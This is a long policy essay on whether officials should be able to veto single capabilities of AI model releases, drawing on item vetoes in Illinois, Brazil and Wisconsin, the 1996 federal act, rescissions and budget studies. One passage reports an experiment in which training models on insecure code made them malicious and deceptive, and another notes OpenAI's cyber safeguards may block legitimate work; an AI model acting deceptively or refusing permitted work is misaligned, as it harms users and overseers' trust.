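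The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration that can hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions from it. It points to China's algorithm registry, which began as a light requirement after deployment. Regulators later withheld approval until a model's safety and ideology satisfied them. The progressive Center for American Progress also complains that President Trump has created "de facto licensing" in near-total secrecy, without explicit authority from Congress.

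### What Cato would accept

Londoño asks Congress for a law with checks on regulators and clear parameters that apply only to significant risks. The Cato Institute's guide to the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2026 draft bill, gives more detail on what the institute might accept.

The draft would require AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each new model. Independent auditors, licensed by the government, would check these documents against the company's unredacted records. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would get $100 million a year and evaluate models itself. If something went wrong, regulators could use the documents to judge whether the company had been negligent or whether the accident had been unforeseeable.

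Cato thinks the June draft addresses most safety concerns without an overly prescriptive review before release. It worries that licensing the auditors could lead to regulatory capture, and that most of the main provisions would expire after three years. Its guide covers only that draft, so Cato's approval does not extend to the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, the bill that followed in July.

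Supporters of official powers can reply that published criteria and deadlines would address much of the complaint about arbitrariness. The Next Web reports that more than 25 organisations from left and right have asked the White House to publish its framework for voluntary testing. An article from Brookings goes much further than Cato would, proposing that every frontier model need a licence based on independent audits, with a neutral technical agency setting the standards. A law on partial override could list the capabilities officials may reject, set a deadline for each decision and let the developer appeal to a court.

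Such a law would narrow officials' discretion without removing it. Someone would still have to judge whether a model was too good at writing exploits, and officials could act against one company while ignoring a rival. Government approval can also make it unclear who is responsible. In *Cato’s Londoño* (Cato Institute, 2026), Londoño asks whether a company could still be liable for a false safety claim if the government had approved its model. An order rejecting one feature would raise the same question about the features it left in place.

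### Advice without a veto

Others want officials to see models early but have no power to block their release. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests an advisory role in a newsletter article reposted by Encode, an AI advocacy group. She says it would have been better if CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had received early access to Mythos and worked with infrastructure companies on their defences.

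Toner worries that many of the worst risks come from how developers use models internally. Barriers to release would not prevent those risks, and would lengthen the time that a company has an advanced model the public and independent experts cannot examine. The same applies to a single feature, since a developer could remove the ability to write exploits from the public version and keep it for its own staff. An order could also cover internal use, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, but it would then go beyond deciding what is released.

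In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argues that government approval would create a false sense of security, because laboratory tests can reveal only a limited amount about a technology with so many uses. He still supports voluntary testing, since officials may know things about foreign adversaries and government systems that companies don't. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, likewise expects mandatory vetting to do little for security while harming innovation and competition. Legal and policy scholars Kevin Frazier and Dean Ball have proposed a voluntary system in which CAISI would "kick the tires" of new models. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discuss that proposal and why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to make vetting mandatory.

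OpenAI's objection is narrower. It limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", partly because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. OpenAI does not oppose all federal rules. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a blueprint for federal regulation that the company had published earlier that month.

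Advice is most useful when the developer has its own reasons to follow it. If officials find that a safeguard fails, the developer may fix it to avoid embarrassment. But in the four-part example, exploit writing does far more harm than good, and much of the harm would fall on people who never use the model. A developer that bears little of that harm might keep the feature even if it accepted the officials' analysis.

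Advice can also become an order in practice. Londoño calls the current US arrangement "a licensing system in disguise", because officials who lack a formal veto can retaliate with export controls or other powers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would share the details of its voluntary framework only with a select group of companies. That secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer had removed a feature because officials persuaded it or threatened it.

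### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should focus on large AI developers and their conduct as a whole, an approach called entity-based regulation. Their sample statute would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI.

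They think the properties of individual models are a poor basis for deciding when rules apply. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The same month, OpenAI introduced o1, which performs better on many tasks when it has more time to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

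Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law that applied whenever a model had a dangerous capability would give developers a reason not to look for one. A power to reject capabilities could create the same incentive unless the law also required developers to test for them.

Some dangers don't come from a single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also create a danger by combining two of its own models, such as a powerful AI agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it.

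Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after shipping it. Regulating the developer also avoids having to define a "new" model, which is hard when companies constantly retrain models and combine them with other software. An order against one feature would raise the same problem whenever the developer updated the model.

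But the paper is mainly about which companies the law should cover, and it leaves open what the law should require. The requirements could range from disclosure, to independent auditors and a chief risk officer, to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. The paper also allows some role for rules about models and uses.

Rules about conduct still need a remedy when one capability turns out to be dangerous. A regulator could fine a developer for careless testing, but the fine would not stop the model from writing exploits. Somebody would have to restrict that capability or withdraw the model. A law could therefore apply to companies based on their spending and still include partial override among its remedies.

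### The free-speech objection

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank, compares AI models to software, publishing and speech. It notes that the United States has long rejected government approval of speech before publication and instead holds people liable for unlawful speech afterwards.

Stopping speech in advance is called prior restraint, and courts presume that a direct ban on publication is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing classified defence research. To justify such a ban, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

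Whether the First Amendment protects a part of an AI system depends on whether that part counts as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, because engineers write them and use them to exchange ideas. In *Bernstein*, a case about encryption software, a federal district court treated the program's source code as speech. The appeals court did not extend that reasoning to object code, which gives instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher think a model's weights are more like object code, and so probably unprotected.

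Writing in September 2025, Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's answers, because people can use a model to express something and also have a right to receive speech, including foreign propaganda. Their argument doesn't depend on the model having rights. The Supreme Court had not ruled at that time on whether software or language model output is speech. In its analysis of the June draft, the Cato Institute goes further and claims that AI tools themselves are speech because they represent their developers' views and choices.

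A licensing scheme is a milder form of prior restraint, and courts may allow it if it includes four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing;
- prompt decisions;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify any refusal.

Mark and Scher expect that approval regulation for AI could meet these conditions. The safeguards would also address several of Cato's complaints about the June order, even if Cato would still prefer no licence.

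### Defending a narrow order in court

An order against one named capability is easier to defend in court than a full block because it restricts less speech. If a court applies strict scrutiny, its most demanding test, the government must show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A block that also stopped people using the model for translation and tutoring would be hard to describe as narrow.

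But naming the capability could lead a court to apply strict scrutiny, because courts treat a rule as content-based if it singles out particular topics or views. An order that a model must not explain how to make a biological weapon names a topic. A refusal to approve the release of any model with inadequate security might count as content-neutral, and the government would then only have to show that the refusal is substantially related to an important interest. The narrow order might therefore face a harder test but have a better chance of passing it.

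Whether a restriction survives in court also depends on the capability it targets. Courts have upheld restrictions on software, including software for making untraceable guns, because of what it does. Officials could likewise argue that a restriction on exploits regulates what the code does. A ban on editing images of real people would probably be harder to defend, because such images include satire and the government's interest in stopping them may be less compelling.

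Even a narrow order can restrict too little or too much. A court might ask why officials had restricted one company's model when rival models could do the same thing, as Anthropic said in June that they could. If the developer had to retrain the model, its answers on unrelated subjects might change. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which training models to write insecure code sometimes made them malicious and deceptive in other contexts.

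### When developers decide alone

Developers already restrict features without government orders. OpenAI decided which cybersecurity requests GPT-5.6 would refuse and how much access different users would get. It warned that its safeguards might occasionally interfere with legitimate work. A security researcher who loses a useful feature can complain to the company but generally has no outside body to appeal to.

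Opponents of official control can argue that a customer is free to try a competitor, whereas a government can restrict every company at once. This argument is strong if competitors offer something similar, but weaker if the few leading developers all adopt the same safeguards. It doesn't apply to a hospital that criminals attack with an exploit the model wrote, because the hospital can't protect itself by switching developers.

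The public also depends on developers to report what has gone wrong. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out that people learned about the summer's AI hacking incidents because the companies chose to disclose them. If OpenAI or Anthropic had kept quiet, the article argues, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or required the company to reveal them.

The audits in the June draft would reduce that dependence. Auditors would have to alert the Attorney General if a company's violations posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and penalties for knowingly false statements about risk management could reach $1 million per violation per day. But a company that honestly disclosed a dangerous capability and planned for its risks would still have wide latitude to release it.

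## How selective vetoes work in budgets and legislation

All three views depend partly on guesses about what officials would do with a power to reject one part of a release. Governments have long experience with a similar power over bills, the item veto. Illinois voters gave their governor one in 1884, although no governor used it for 15 years. Today 44 of the 50 US states have some form of item veto. The exceptions are Indiana, Nevada, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Rhode Island and Vermont. The rules vary considerably from place to place, and most of the trouble has come from how small a piece the executive may strike and what happens if nobody acts after a veto.

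### From bill to law

Suppose a state legislature passes a budget bill with $40 million for roads, $10 million for parks and $25 million for a stadium. With an ordinary veto, a governor who dislikes the stadium would have to reject all $75 million. With an item veto, the procedure goes like this:

1. The bill reaches the governor, who has a fixed time to act. In Illinois it is 60 days, and a bill she ignores becomes law.
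2. She strikes the stadium and signs the rest.
3. The money for roads and parks becomes law.
4. The stadium item goes back to the legislature, which can vote to restore it. In Illinois this takes three-fifths of the members voting in each chamber.
5. If the vote fails, or nobody calls one, the stadium gets nothing.

Illinois is a useful example because its governor has three selective vetoes as well as the ordinary one.

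| Veto | Bills it applies to | What the governor does | If the legislature does nothing | Votes to restore the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Spending bills | Strikes an item | The item is lost and the rest is law | Three-fifths of those voting in each chamber |
| Reduction | Spending bills | Lowers an amount | The lower amount stands | A majority of all members of each chamber |
| Amendatory | Any bill | Returns the whole bill with proposed changes | The whole bill dies | Three-fifths of those voting in each chamber |

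With a reduction veto, the governor could cut the stadium's funding to $15 million, and the builders could start spending it at once. An amendatory veto is slower. If a bill requires landlords to register by January and the governor wants July, she sends the whole bill back with that change, and none of it becomes law until the legislature accepts the new date by a simple majority or overrides her veto.

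An AI oversight body could have a version of each of these powers. It could remove a component, cap how much people may use it, or hold back the whole release until the developer agrees to a condition. The amendatory veto is the closest of the three to a whole-release veto, since the public gets nothing while the two sides negotiate, but the governor has to say exactly what changes she would accept.

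Under the Illinois constitution of 1818, a council of the governor and the supreme court justices could veto only whole bills, but it had to give reasons and suggest revisions. It vetoed 104 bills, and the legislature amended about two-thirds of them along the lines the council had suggested. This supports the argument that a veto over a whole AI release can work as an informal partial veto, at least if the overseer must explain its decision.

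The convention that wrote the state's 1970 constitution expected governors to use the amendatory veto mainly to correct minor technical errors. Governors used it 200 times between 1971 and 1975, mostly over policy. The legislature accepted the changes in 153 of those cases and overrode the governor in six. Legislators proposed limiting the power to technical corrections, but voters rejected the idea in 1974.

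### Brazil's partial veto

Most US governors can use an item veto only on spending, but Brazil's president can veto part of any bill. In 2012, for example, President Dilma Rousseff vetoed portions of a forestry bill that critics thought would cause a new wave of deforestation in the Amazon, and the rest became law.

Brazil's president can veto part of a bill, but the constitution requires her to strike the complete text of an article, paragraph or numbered item, so she cannot remove a single word from a sentence. The vetoed text then goes to a joint session of Congress, which can restore it with an absolute majority of the deputies and of the senators. Most US states set a higher threshold for an override, either two-thirds or three-fifths.

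This combination makes Brazil's veto broad in subject but fairly coarse. It is closer to what an AI oversight body would need than an American item veto is, because most objectionable parts of a release are not sums of money. For example, an overseer that could limit only how much computing a customer buys would have little control over what the model did with it.

### How Wisconsin's governors came to write laws

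By contrast, Wisconsin's governor can partially veto only spending bills, but can strike very small parts of them. The history of this veto shows how a governor can use the power to reject provisions to create new ones.

Wisconsin's partial veto dates from a 1930 amendment to the state constitution, which lets the governor approve spending bills "in whole or in part". Ballotpedia's *How Wisconsin’s partial veto power has evolved through 95 years* (2025) gives the original arguments. Wisconsin had begun putting all its spending into a single bill, and the amendment's sponsor, State Senator Thomas Duncan, complained that a governor could stop bad budget legislation only by vetoing everything. Philip La Follette, then running for governor, opposed the amendment as a step towards concentrating power in the executive. Voters approved the amendment with 62.2% of the vote, even though they also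 elected La Follette, with 64.8%.

Wisconsin's partial veto amendment did not define a "part". In 1935 the state supreme court allowed any deletion that left a "complete, entire, and workable law", and governors gradually discovered how much this permitted. In 1973 Patrick Lucey struck the 2 from a $25 million appropriation, leaving $5 million. Two years later he struck the word "not" from the phrase "not less than 50 percent", which reversed its meaning. In 1983 Anthony Earl cut a 121-word paragraph to a 22-word sentence, which moved a type of appeal from the courts to a state commission.

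Striking single letters to spell new words became known as the Vanna White veto, after the woman who turns the letters on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Governor Tommy Thompson of Wisconsin, a Republican, used hundreds of partial vetoes to rewrite bills from a Democratic legislature. When the state senate sued, the court ruled in 1988 that it was up to the people to correct any excesses. In 1990, 60.5% of voters approved an amendment that forbids the governor to create a new word by striking letters.

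Governors could still combine words from different sentences. In 2005 Jim Doyle, a Democrat, vetoed all but 20 words of a 752-word section, leaving a sentence that moved $427 million from the transport fund to the general fund to support schools. Critics called this the Frankenstein veto. In 2008, 70.6% of voters approved a ban on making a new sentence from parts of two or more others.

Neither amendment mentioned numbers. In 2017 Governor Scott Walker, a Republican, used his veto to extend a one-year limit on certain school taxes to 1,001 years, according to WXPR's *Two Republican constitutional amendments pass, one fails. Here’s what that means*.

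### The 400-year veto

The best-known deletion came in 2023 in Wisconsin, which limits how much revenue school districts may raise per pupil. Governor Tony Evers, a Democrat, had proposed raising the limit by $350 in the first year and $650 in the second, with later increases tied to inflation. The Republican legislature instead passed a bill that raised it by $325 in each of the 2023–24 and 2024–25 school years, with no automatic increases after that.

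Evers struck the words between the two dates and some of the digits. He removed the "20" and the hyphen from "2024–25", leaving "2425". The law now allowed an extra $325 a year from 2023 to 2425, or 402 years instead of two. The change let districts raise more money but did not require them to. The state senate voted to override the veto, but the assembly declined to hold a vote, so the deletion stood.

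Two taxpayers sued. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Lemieux v. Evers* (2025), the justices upheld the veto on 18 April by four votes to three. The court applied four rules from its earlier cases:

- The remaining text must be a complete and workable law.
- The bill must itself contain an appropriation.
- The new law must have something to do with the subject of the original bill.
- The governor may strike words, letters and numbers, subject to the bans of 1990 and 2008.

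The taxpayers accepted that the veto met these rules but made two other arguments. The first was that a governor who may approve a bill only "in part" cannot turn two years into 402, since 402 is not part of two. They relied on a 1995 case in which the court allowed a governor to cross out $350,000 and write in $250,000 because the smaller sum was part of the larger one.

Justice Jill Karofsky answered that the 1995 rule covers only new dollar amounts that a governor writes in, whereas Evers had deleted text. Justice Rebecca Dallet agreed with the result for a different reason. She thought the constitution required only that the remaining text be a complete and workable law, and that the court's precedents let a governor change the substance of a bill. In 1976 the court had upheld a veto that turned optional local referendums on tax increases into compulsory ones. So four justices rejected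 the argument, but no single reason had a majority.

The second argument was that the 1990 ban on making new words should also cover new numbers. The majority replied that "letters" does not include digits.

Justice Brian Hagedorn, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the legislature makes laws and the governor may only reject them, and that nobody in either chamber had proposed or voted for a 402-year increase. He accused the majority of treating a bill as "a set of alphanumeric ingredients" from which the governor could make whatever law he liked. He wanted the court to abandon the precedents that had allowed this.

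In its brief in *Lemieux v. Evers*, the State Democracy Research Initiative at the University of Wisconsin–Madison took a more moderate position. It argued that the partial veto is a broad power that lets the governor depart from what the legislature intended, but that its purpose is to separate measures the legislature has joined together, not to craft new ones. Under that test, Evers could perhaps have struck the second year and kept the first, because the legislature had approved an increase for each, but he could not have added 400 years.

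This seems the better test for a veto, but even an ordinary item veto can leave behind a package that would never have passed, if some legislators voted for the roads only to get the stadium. The test under the 1935 rule is whether the remainder works as a law, and the brief's test is whether somebody had agreed to each piece of it. Neither test covers whether anyone would have wanted the remainder by itself.

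### How the legislature answered

Karofsky acknowledged that a change of 400 years was "significant and attention-grabbing", and said the legislature could respond by changing the limit in a later budget, proposing a constitutional amendment, or keeping policies out of spending bills so that the governor could not edit them.

The court soon confirmed that the last option works. *Developments in the Governor's Partial Veto Authority* (McCarthy, 2025) describes a bill that created two accounts for literacy programmes but put no money in them. Evers merged the accounts by deleting text. In June 2025 all seven justices ruled that a bill that appropriates no money is not a spending bill, so he could not veto part of it. A legislature can therefore protect a new programme by creating it in one bill and funding it in another.

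By then the power looked vulnerable in court as well. Godar (2025), in *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2024-25 Term Review and 2025-26 Preview*, counted at least four justices who seemed open to narrowing it: the three dissenters and Dallet, who had written that she would reconsider the precedents in a suitable case. Without waiting for such a case, the legislature approved an amendment in two consecutive sessions, as the constitution requires, and the governor could not veto it. Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin voters to decide on a constitutional amendment* (2026) gives the final votes as 18 to 15 in the senate and 54 to 41 in the assembly.

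The amendment bars the governor from using the partial veto to create or increase any tax or fee, or to authorise anyone else to do so. Voters approved it on 3 November 2026 by 50.7% to 49.3%, according to the count WXPR reported that week. FOX6 News' *Wisconsin election results*, which uses Associated Press figures, also lists it as approved. These are early counts, and the narrow margin could shift slightly before the state certifies the result.

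Rick Esenberg, whose conservative law firm campaigned for the amendment, told Isthmus (2026) that most people would think it crazy for a governor to make laws by playing Scrabble with the legislature's text. Debra Cronmiller of the League of Women Voters, which opposed the amendment, called the partial veto an important tool for passing legislation when different parties control the two branches. She also suspected that some people had simply voted against taxes.

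The new rule doesn't undo the 2023 veto, so districts keep their 400 years unless a later legislature changes the law. Earlier amendments banned particular editing techniques, and governors found others, so this one bans a result, whichever characters the governor strikes to reach it. But it covers only taxes and fees. As worded, a governor could still strike a "not" from a rule about something else, or stretch a one-year ban on a tax to 1,001 years, as Walker did.

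Some Republican legislators had proposed a more thorough solution in February 2025. Under their amendment, a governor could veto only whole sections of a spending bill, and only if each could stand alone as a complete and workable law. Brazil has a similar rule. The amendment would have ended the editing altogether but made the veto blunter, because a legislature could protect a bad provision by writing it into the same section as a good one.

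### The Line Item Veto Act of 1996

US presidents have asked for an item veto since before the Civil War. Congress passed an item veto act in 1996, and President Bill Clinton signed it. The Constitution lets a president only sign or return a whole bill, so Congress designed the act to achieve the effect of an item veto in another way.

The president first signed the entire bill into law. Within five days he could send Congress a special message cancelling an amount of ordinary spending, a new item of benefit spending, or a tax break with only a few beneficiaries. He had to find that each cancellation would reduce the deficit without impairing essential government functions or harming the national interest. The cancellation took effect as soon as Congress received the message. Congress could pass a bill to reverse it, but the president could veto that bill, so in practice Congress needed two-thirds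 of each chamber to overrule him.

Clinton used the power 82 times. Six members of Congress had already sued to stop the Act, but the Supreme Court dismissed their case because none of them had suffered a particular injury. Parties that had lost money then sued, with New York City and several healthcare organisations challenging one cancellation and a cooperative of Idaho potato growers challenging another.

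In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that cancelling part of a law amounts to amending it. Under the Constitution, making or changing a law requires both chambers to pass the same text and present it to the president, who accepts or rejects all of it. A cancellation left in force a text that neither chamber had passed. Hagedorn made much the same argument in his Wisconsin dissent.

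Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought that cancelling an item of spending was no different from declining to spend the money, which Congress had often let presidents do. Justice Stephen Breyer, also dissenting, saw the Act as an efficient means to a legitimate end and thought it violated nothing in the text of the Constitution. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who was in the majority, thought the Act increased the president's power to reward one group and punish another.

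The ruling would not prevent a US agency from rejecting part of an AI release, because it concerned who may change a statute, and a developer's product is not a statute. Governors can use item vetoes because their state constitutions grant them, but Congress could give an agency power over releases through ordinary legislation, subject to the First Amendment limits that Mark and Scher describe. Kennedy's worry also applies to AI and is much the same as Londoño's.

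### Asking Congress to cancel money

A president who objects to one item cannot veto it alone but can ask Congress to cancel it, which is called rescission. Congress created this procedure in the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, after President Richard Nixon repeatedly refused to spend money on programmes he disliked.

Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains the steps for canceling appropriations. The president sends Congress a special message listing the appropriations he wants to cancel, and may freeze that money for 45 days of continuous congressional session. During that time Congress can pass a bill to cancel all or some of it, using a fast procedure that prevents a Senate filibuster. If Congress does not pass one, the president must release the money. President Trump sent a request on 3 June 2025, and Congress agreed to cancel about $9 billion.

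An item veto removes an item unless the legislature overrides it, while money proposed for rescission remains available unless the legislature votes to cancel it. In 2006, President George W. Bush proposed something in between, which would have let the president put an item on hold and required Congress to vote on it within ten days. The House passed the bill, but the Senate did not.

The 45-day freeze has a weakness, because most appropriations expire when the fiscal year ends on 30 September. If the president sends his request in late August or September, the money can expire during the freeze without Congress ever approving the request, which is called a pocket rescission.

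Trump used a pocket rescission in 2025 to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid, the first in nearly 50 years. The Supreme Court declined to block it. According to The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*, the court held at an early stage that the plaintiffs probably had no right to sue over the spending, and did not decide whether the tactic was legal.

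On the afternoon of Friday, 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, Trump froze funds again, this time about $810 million. Most of it was domestic spending, including services for refugees and unaccompanied children, education for migrant students and support for minority-owned businesses. The House had already announced that it would not meet again until November.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the request within four days. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concludes that the president may withhold money only temporarily and not past its expiry date, because the Act requires him to release it unless Congress completes a bill cancelling the funding. Cato agrees that the manoeuvre is improper, but points out that the Act doesn't address a request made with fewer than 45 days of session left,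 and that no administration has faced consequences for using that gap.

The money expired on 30 September. The next day California and six other states sued in federal court in San Francisco, according to *States Sue Trump Over 'Theft' Of $810M Congressional Funds* (Berg, 2026). By 2 October the administration faced several lawsuits, according to *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (Roll Call, 2026). The 2025 order doesn't settle these cases, partly because the court then gave weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs.

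Congress could close the gap by changing the dates. Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* mentions a bill from Representative Brendan Boyle that would make the White House release funds at least 90 days before they expire. Congress could also forbid rescission requests in the last quarter of the fiscal year. Republican leaders have so far resisted that ban, though some senior Republicans call pocket rescissions illegal. The Cato Institute's *Republicans Should Cut Waste While Avoiding Pocket Rescissions* (2026) warns Republicans that a future Democratic president could freeze money for defence or immigration enforcement in the same way.

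### What carries over to AI

A law on partial override could borrow several features from these powers, starting with a definition of what officials may strike. Brazil's president can strike an article or a paragraph, while for decades Wisconsin's governors could strike anything the constitution did not expressly protect. An AI law could list the components and capabilities that officials may reject.

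A rule for partial overrides would also need to say that officials can only narrow a release. Suppose a developer offers exploit writing "to vetted security teams only". If an overseer struck those last words, many more people would get the capability. No regulator is likely to do that on purpose, but one might order a developer to remove a monitoring tool because it invades users' privacy, which could make every other part of the model riskier. As with the 402-year law, what remained would work, but nobody would have proposed it.

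Deadlines can also apply to AI releases, provided that the law says what happens when one passes. In Illinois, a bill becomes law if the governor does nothing for 60 days. An AI law could treat silence as approval, which favours the developer, or as refusal, which lets officials block a feature by ignoring it. Pocket rescissions also show that a temporary hold can have the same effect as a permanent one if what is being held loses its value in the meantime. If officials suspended a feature under one of the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders, then again under a new one, the feature might be obsolete before anyone ruled on whether the first order was justified.

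The process for reversing a veto needs more adapting for AI releases. When a governor strikes a budget item, the legislature that wrote it can vote to restore it. A developer can't have the same right, because it would override every rejection. A third party, most likely a court or an appeals board, would have to decide instead. Legislators can restore funding for a stadium without special expertise, but this third party would need the technical knowledge to judge whether a capability was as dangerous as officials claimed.

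The precision of a selective veto may not carry over to AI models. When Evers struck a "20" and a hyphen, anyone could read what was left, and the wording of every other provision in the budget stayed the same. Lawyers on both sides could argue about whether he was allowed to do this, but they agreed on what he had done. A model has no equivalent text to strike, so two developers could follow the same order to remove exploit writing and produce models that behave differently on ordinary programming. The overseer would have to test each model to find out what it had approved.

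## Whether selective vetoes change outcomes

Wisconsin's governors have clearly changed individual laws by deleting parts of them. It is harder to tell whether selective vetoes make budgets better, or even different overall, because legislators write each bill knowing what the governor can veto. They may leave out a provision the governor would strike, or write it in a form that can't be struck.

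### Total spending

President Ronald Reagan asked Congress for an item veto in January 1987 so that he could "carve out the boondoggles and pork". Most governors already had one, so its effect, if any, should be visible in state budgets. In *The Line Item Veto and Public Sector Budgets*, Holtz-Eakin (1988) compared 48 states from 1966 to 1983, allowing for differences in income, population, outside grants, assets and debts.

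He first compared each state's average over the whole period. States with the item veto did not spend less. Of five types of spending and revenue, only capital spending differed significantly, and it was higher where governors had the veto. This comparison has just 48 data points, and the few states without the veto may differ in other ways, such as how thrifty their voters are.

Holtz-Eakin then followed each state over time and found larger effects. They were strongest when the other party controlled the legislature but the governor had enough allies there to prevent an override. Adding up his coefficients gives the following estimates of how an item veto changed budgets under these governors.

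| Type of spending | Democratic governor | Republican governor |
|---|---|---|
| Current spending | −9% | No change |
| Capital spending | +1% | −14% |
| Grants to local governments | +10% | +4% |

Deficits fell under both parties, but part of the effect was to move money from the state's own programmes to local governments. Only 14% of the observations involved governors in this position. Hardly any state gained or lost the veto during the period, so the estimates are better evidence of when governors use it than of what happens when a state adopts it.

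De Magalhães and Ferrero (2009) studied taxes in 38 states from 1960 to 2006. They used regression discontinuity to compare states where the governor's party narrowly controlled the legislature with states where it fell just short of control, which should be alike in most other respects. Where governors had an item veto, taxes were 13% higher if the governor's party was in the majority. In the nine states where governors could only veto whole bills, the researchers found no significant difference.

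This suggests that governors facing a hostile legislature used the item veto to hold taxes down. But the second group had only nine states, so the researchers could have missed a real difference there, and we can learn little from their method about states where one party has a large majority. Holtz-Eakin, by contrast, estimated that the veto sometimes increased tax revenue.

A later paper, *Politics, partisanship and the power to veto* (2018), uses more detailed budget data and accounts for party control and the legislature's ability to override. It concludes that the item veto gives governors very little, if any, influence over state budgets. Overall, the evidence that the veto reduces total spending is weak, and any effects depend on the governor and legislature disagreeing.

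The federal experiment was too short to add much evidence. President Clinton made 82 cancellations, and Congress restored 38 of them, all military construction projects, by overriding his veto in February 1998. The 82 cancellations amounted to a small fraction of 1% of federal spending. Some supporters had expected little more. The Los Angeles Times (1995) quoted Representative Michael Castle, a former governor of Delaware, saying the power would not "reduce the budget deficit much".

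### Whose priorities win

A governor can use the item veto to cut her opponents' projects and make room for her own without changing total spending. Holtz-Eakin summarises two early studies that found this kind of use. Abney and Lauth (1985) surveyed state budget officers and concluded that governors used item vetoes mainly for partisan purposes. Gosling (1986) reached a similar conclusion about Wisconsin, where governors also used the veto to change policies that had little to do with spending.

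Both studies are limited, because budget officers may misjudge a governor's motives and Wisconsin's veto is unusually broad. But the record of Tommy Thompson, the Wisconsin governor who rewrote his opponents' bills, fits Gosling's account. In his first two terms he used about 1,500 partial vetoes, none of which the legislature overrode. They cancelled only $150 million in total, an average of $100,000 each.

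Dearden and Husted (1993), in *Do Governors Get What They Want*, tested the idea more directly. For fiscal years 1983 to 1989, they measured the percentage gap between each governor's requested budget and the final one. Under certain political conditions, governors with an item veto got closer to what they had requested. This measure can mislead, because a governor with little power might request only what the legislature will accept, and would then seem to get nearly everything she wanted.

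Governors also use the veto to protect their control over how agencies spend money. Legislators often attach conditions to an appropriation, or add unrelated provisions called riders. Abney and Lauth, in *Gubernatorial Use of the Item Veto for Narrative Deletion*, found that some governors protected their budgets to some extent by striking this text, but legislators did not necessarily write less of it. The governors' success depended heavily on what their state's constitution allowed them to delete.

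### Why few vetoes can mean two things

A lack of vetoes doesn't show whether the veto power changes outcomes. If a governor goes four years without striking a single item, her veto may be useless, perhaps because the legislature would override it, or it may work so well that legislators never send her anything she would strike.

Carter and Schap (1990) argued that an item veto achieves more than an ordinary veto only in "select settings". Brown (2012), in *The Item Veto's Sting*, accepted their logic but questioned how rare those settings are. An item veto makes the legislature bargain over each issue separately, so it can't get a provision the governor opposes accepted by attaching it to one the governor values.

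Brown simulated a million negotiations, placing the governor, the legislature and the existing policy at random. The item veto helped the governor in 50.5% of cases when a bill covered two issues and in 75.3% when it covered three. On average, the veto increased her gain from a two-issue bill by 38% and reduced the legislature's by 22%. He got similar results using estimates of the political positions of real members of Congress.

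These figures show what could happen if politicians bargained as the model assumes. Real legislators choose which issues to combine, and Brown thinks this could make the veto matter more.

Brown suggests that researchers find little effect partly because the veto works as a deterrent. But if it deterred legislators from funding wasteful projects, spending should still be lower in states that have it. Brown also notes that 41 states have a constitutional rule limiting each bill to a single subject. This rule also makes it harder to force unwanted provisions on a governor, so many states without an item veto may have a partial substitute. He also cites a 1998 study by Strauch, which found that governors with an item veto propose systematically different budgets. This makes comparisons with their requests harder to interpret.

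### Good deals that a veto can prevent

A selective veto may change the outcome without improving it. *Veto Institutions, Hostage-taking, and Tacit Cooperation* (Fox and Polborn, 2022) models a legislature and governor from different parties who bargain over projects. One project, such as disaster relief, benefits both parties. Each party also has a good project, which helps it more than it hurts the other party, and a bad project, which hurts the other party more than it helps its own.

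The following figures fit the model. The legislature's good project benefits its own party by 8 and harms the governor's party by 2. The governor's good project benefits the governor's party by 8 and harms the legislature's party by 2. The legislature's bad project benefits its own party by 1 and harms the governor's party by 9.

Suppose disaster relief is worth 12 to each party. If the governor can only veto the whole bill, the legislature will combine relief with both of its own projects. The governor's party gets 12 − 2 − 9 = 1, so she signs. With an item veto, she strikes both projects and keeps the relief. The table shows the combined benefit to the two parties, and what happens if relief is worth only 5 to each.

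| Value of relief to each party | Veto over the whole bill | Item veto | Relief and both good projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| 5 | 16 | 10 | 22 |

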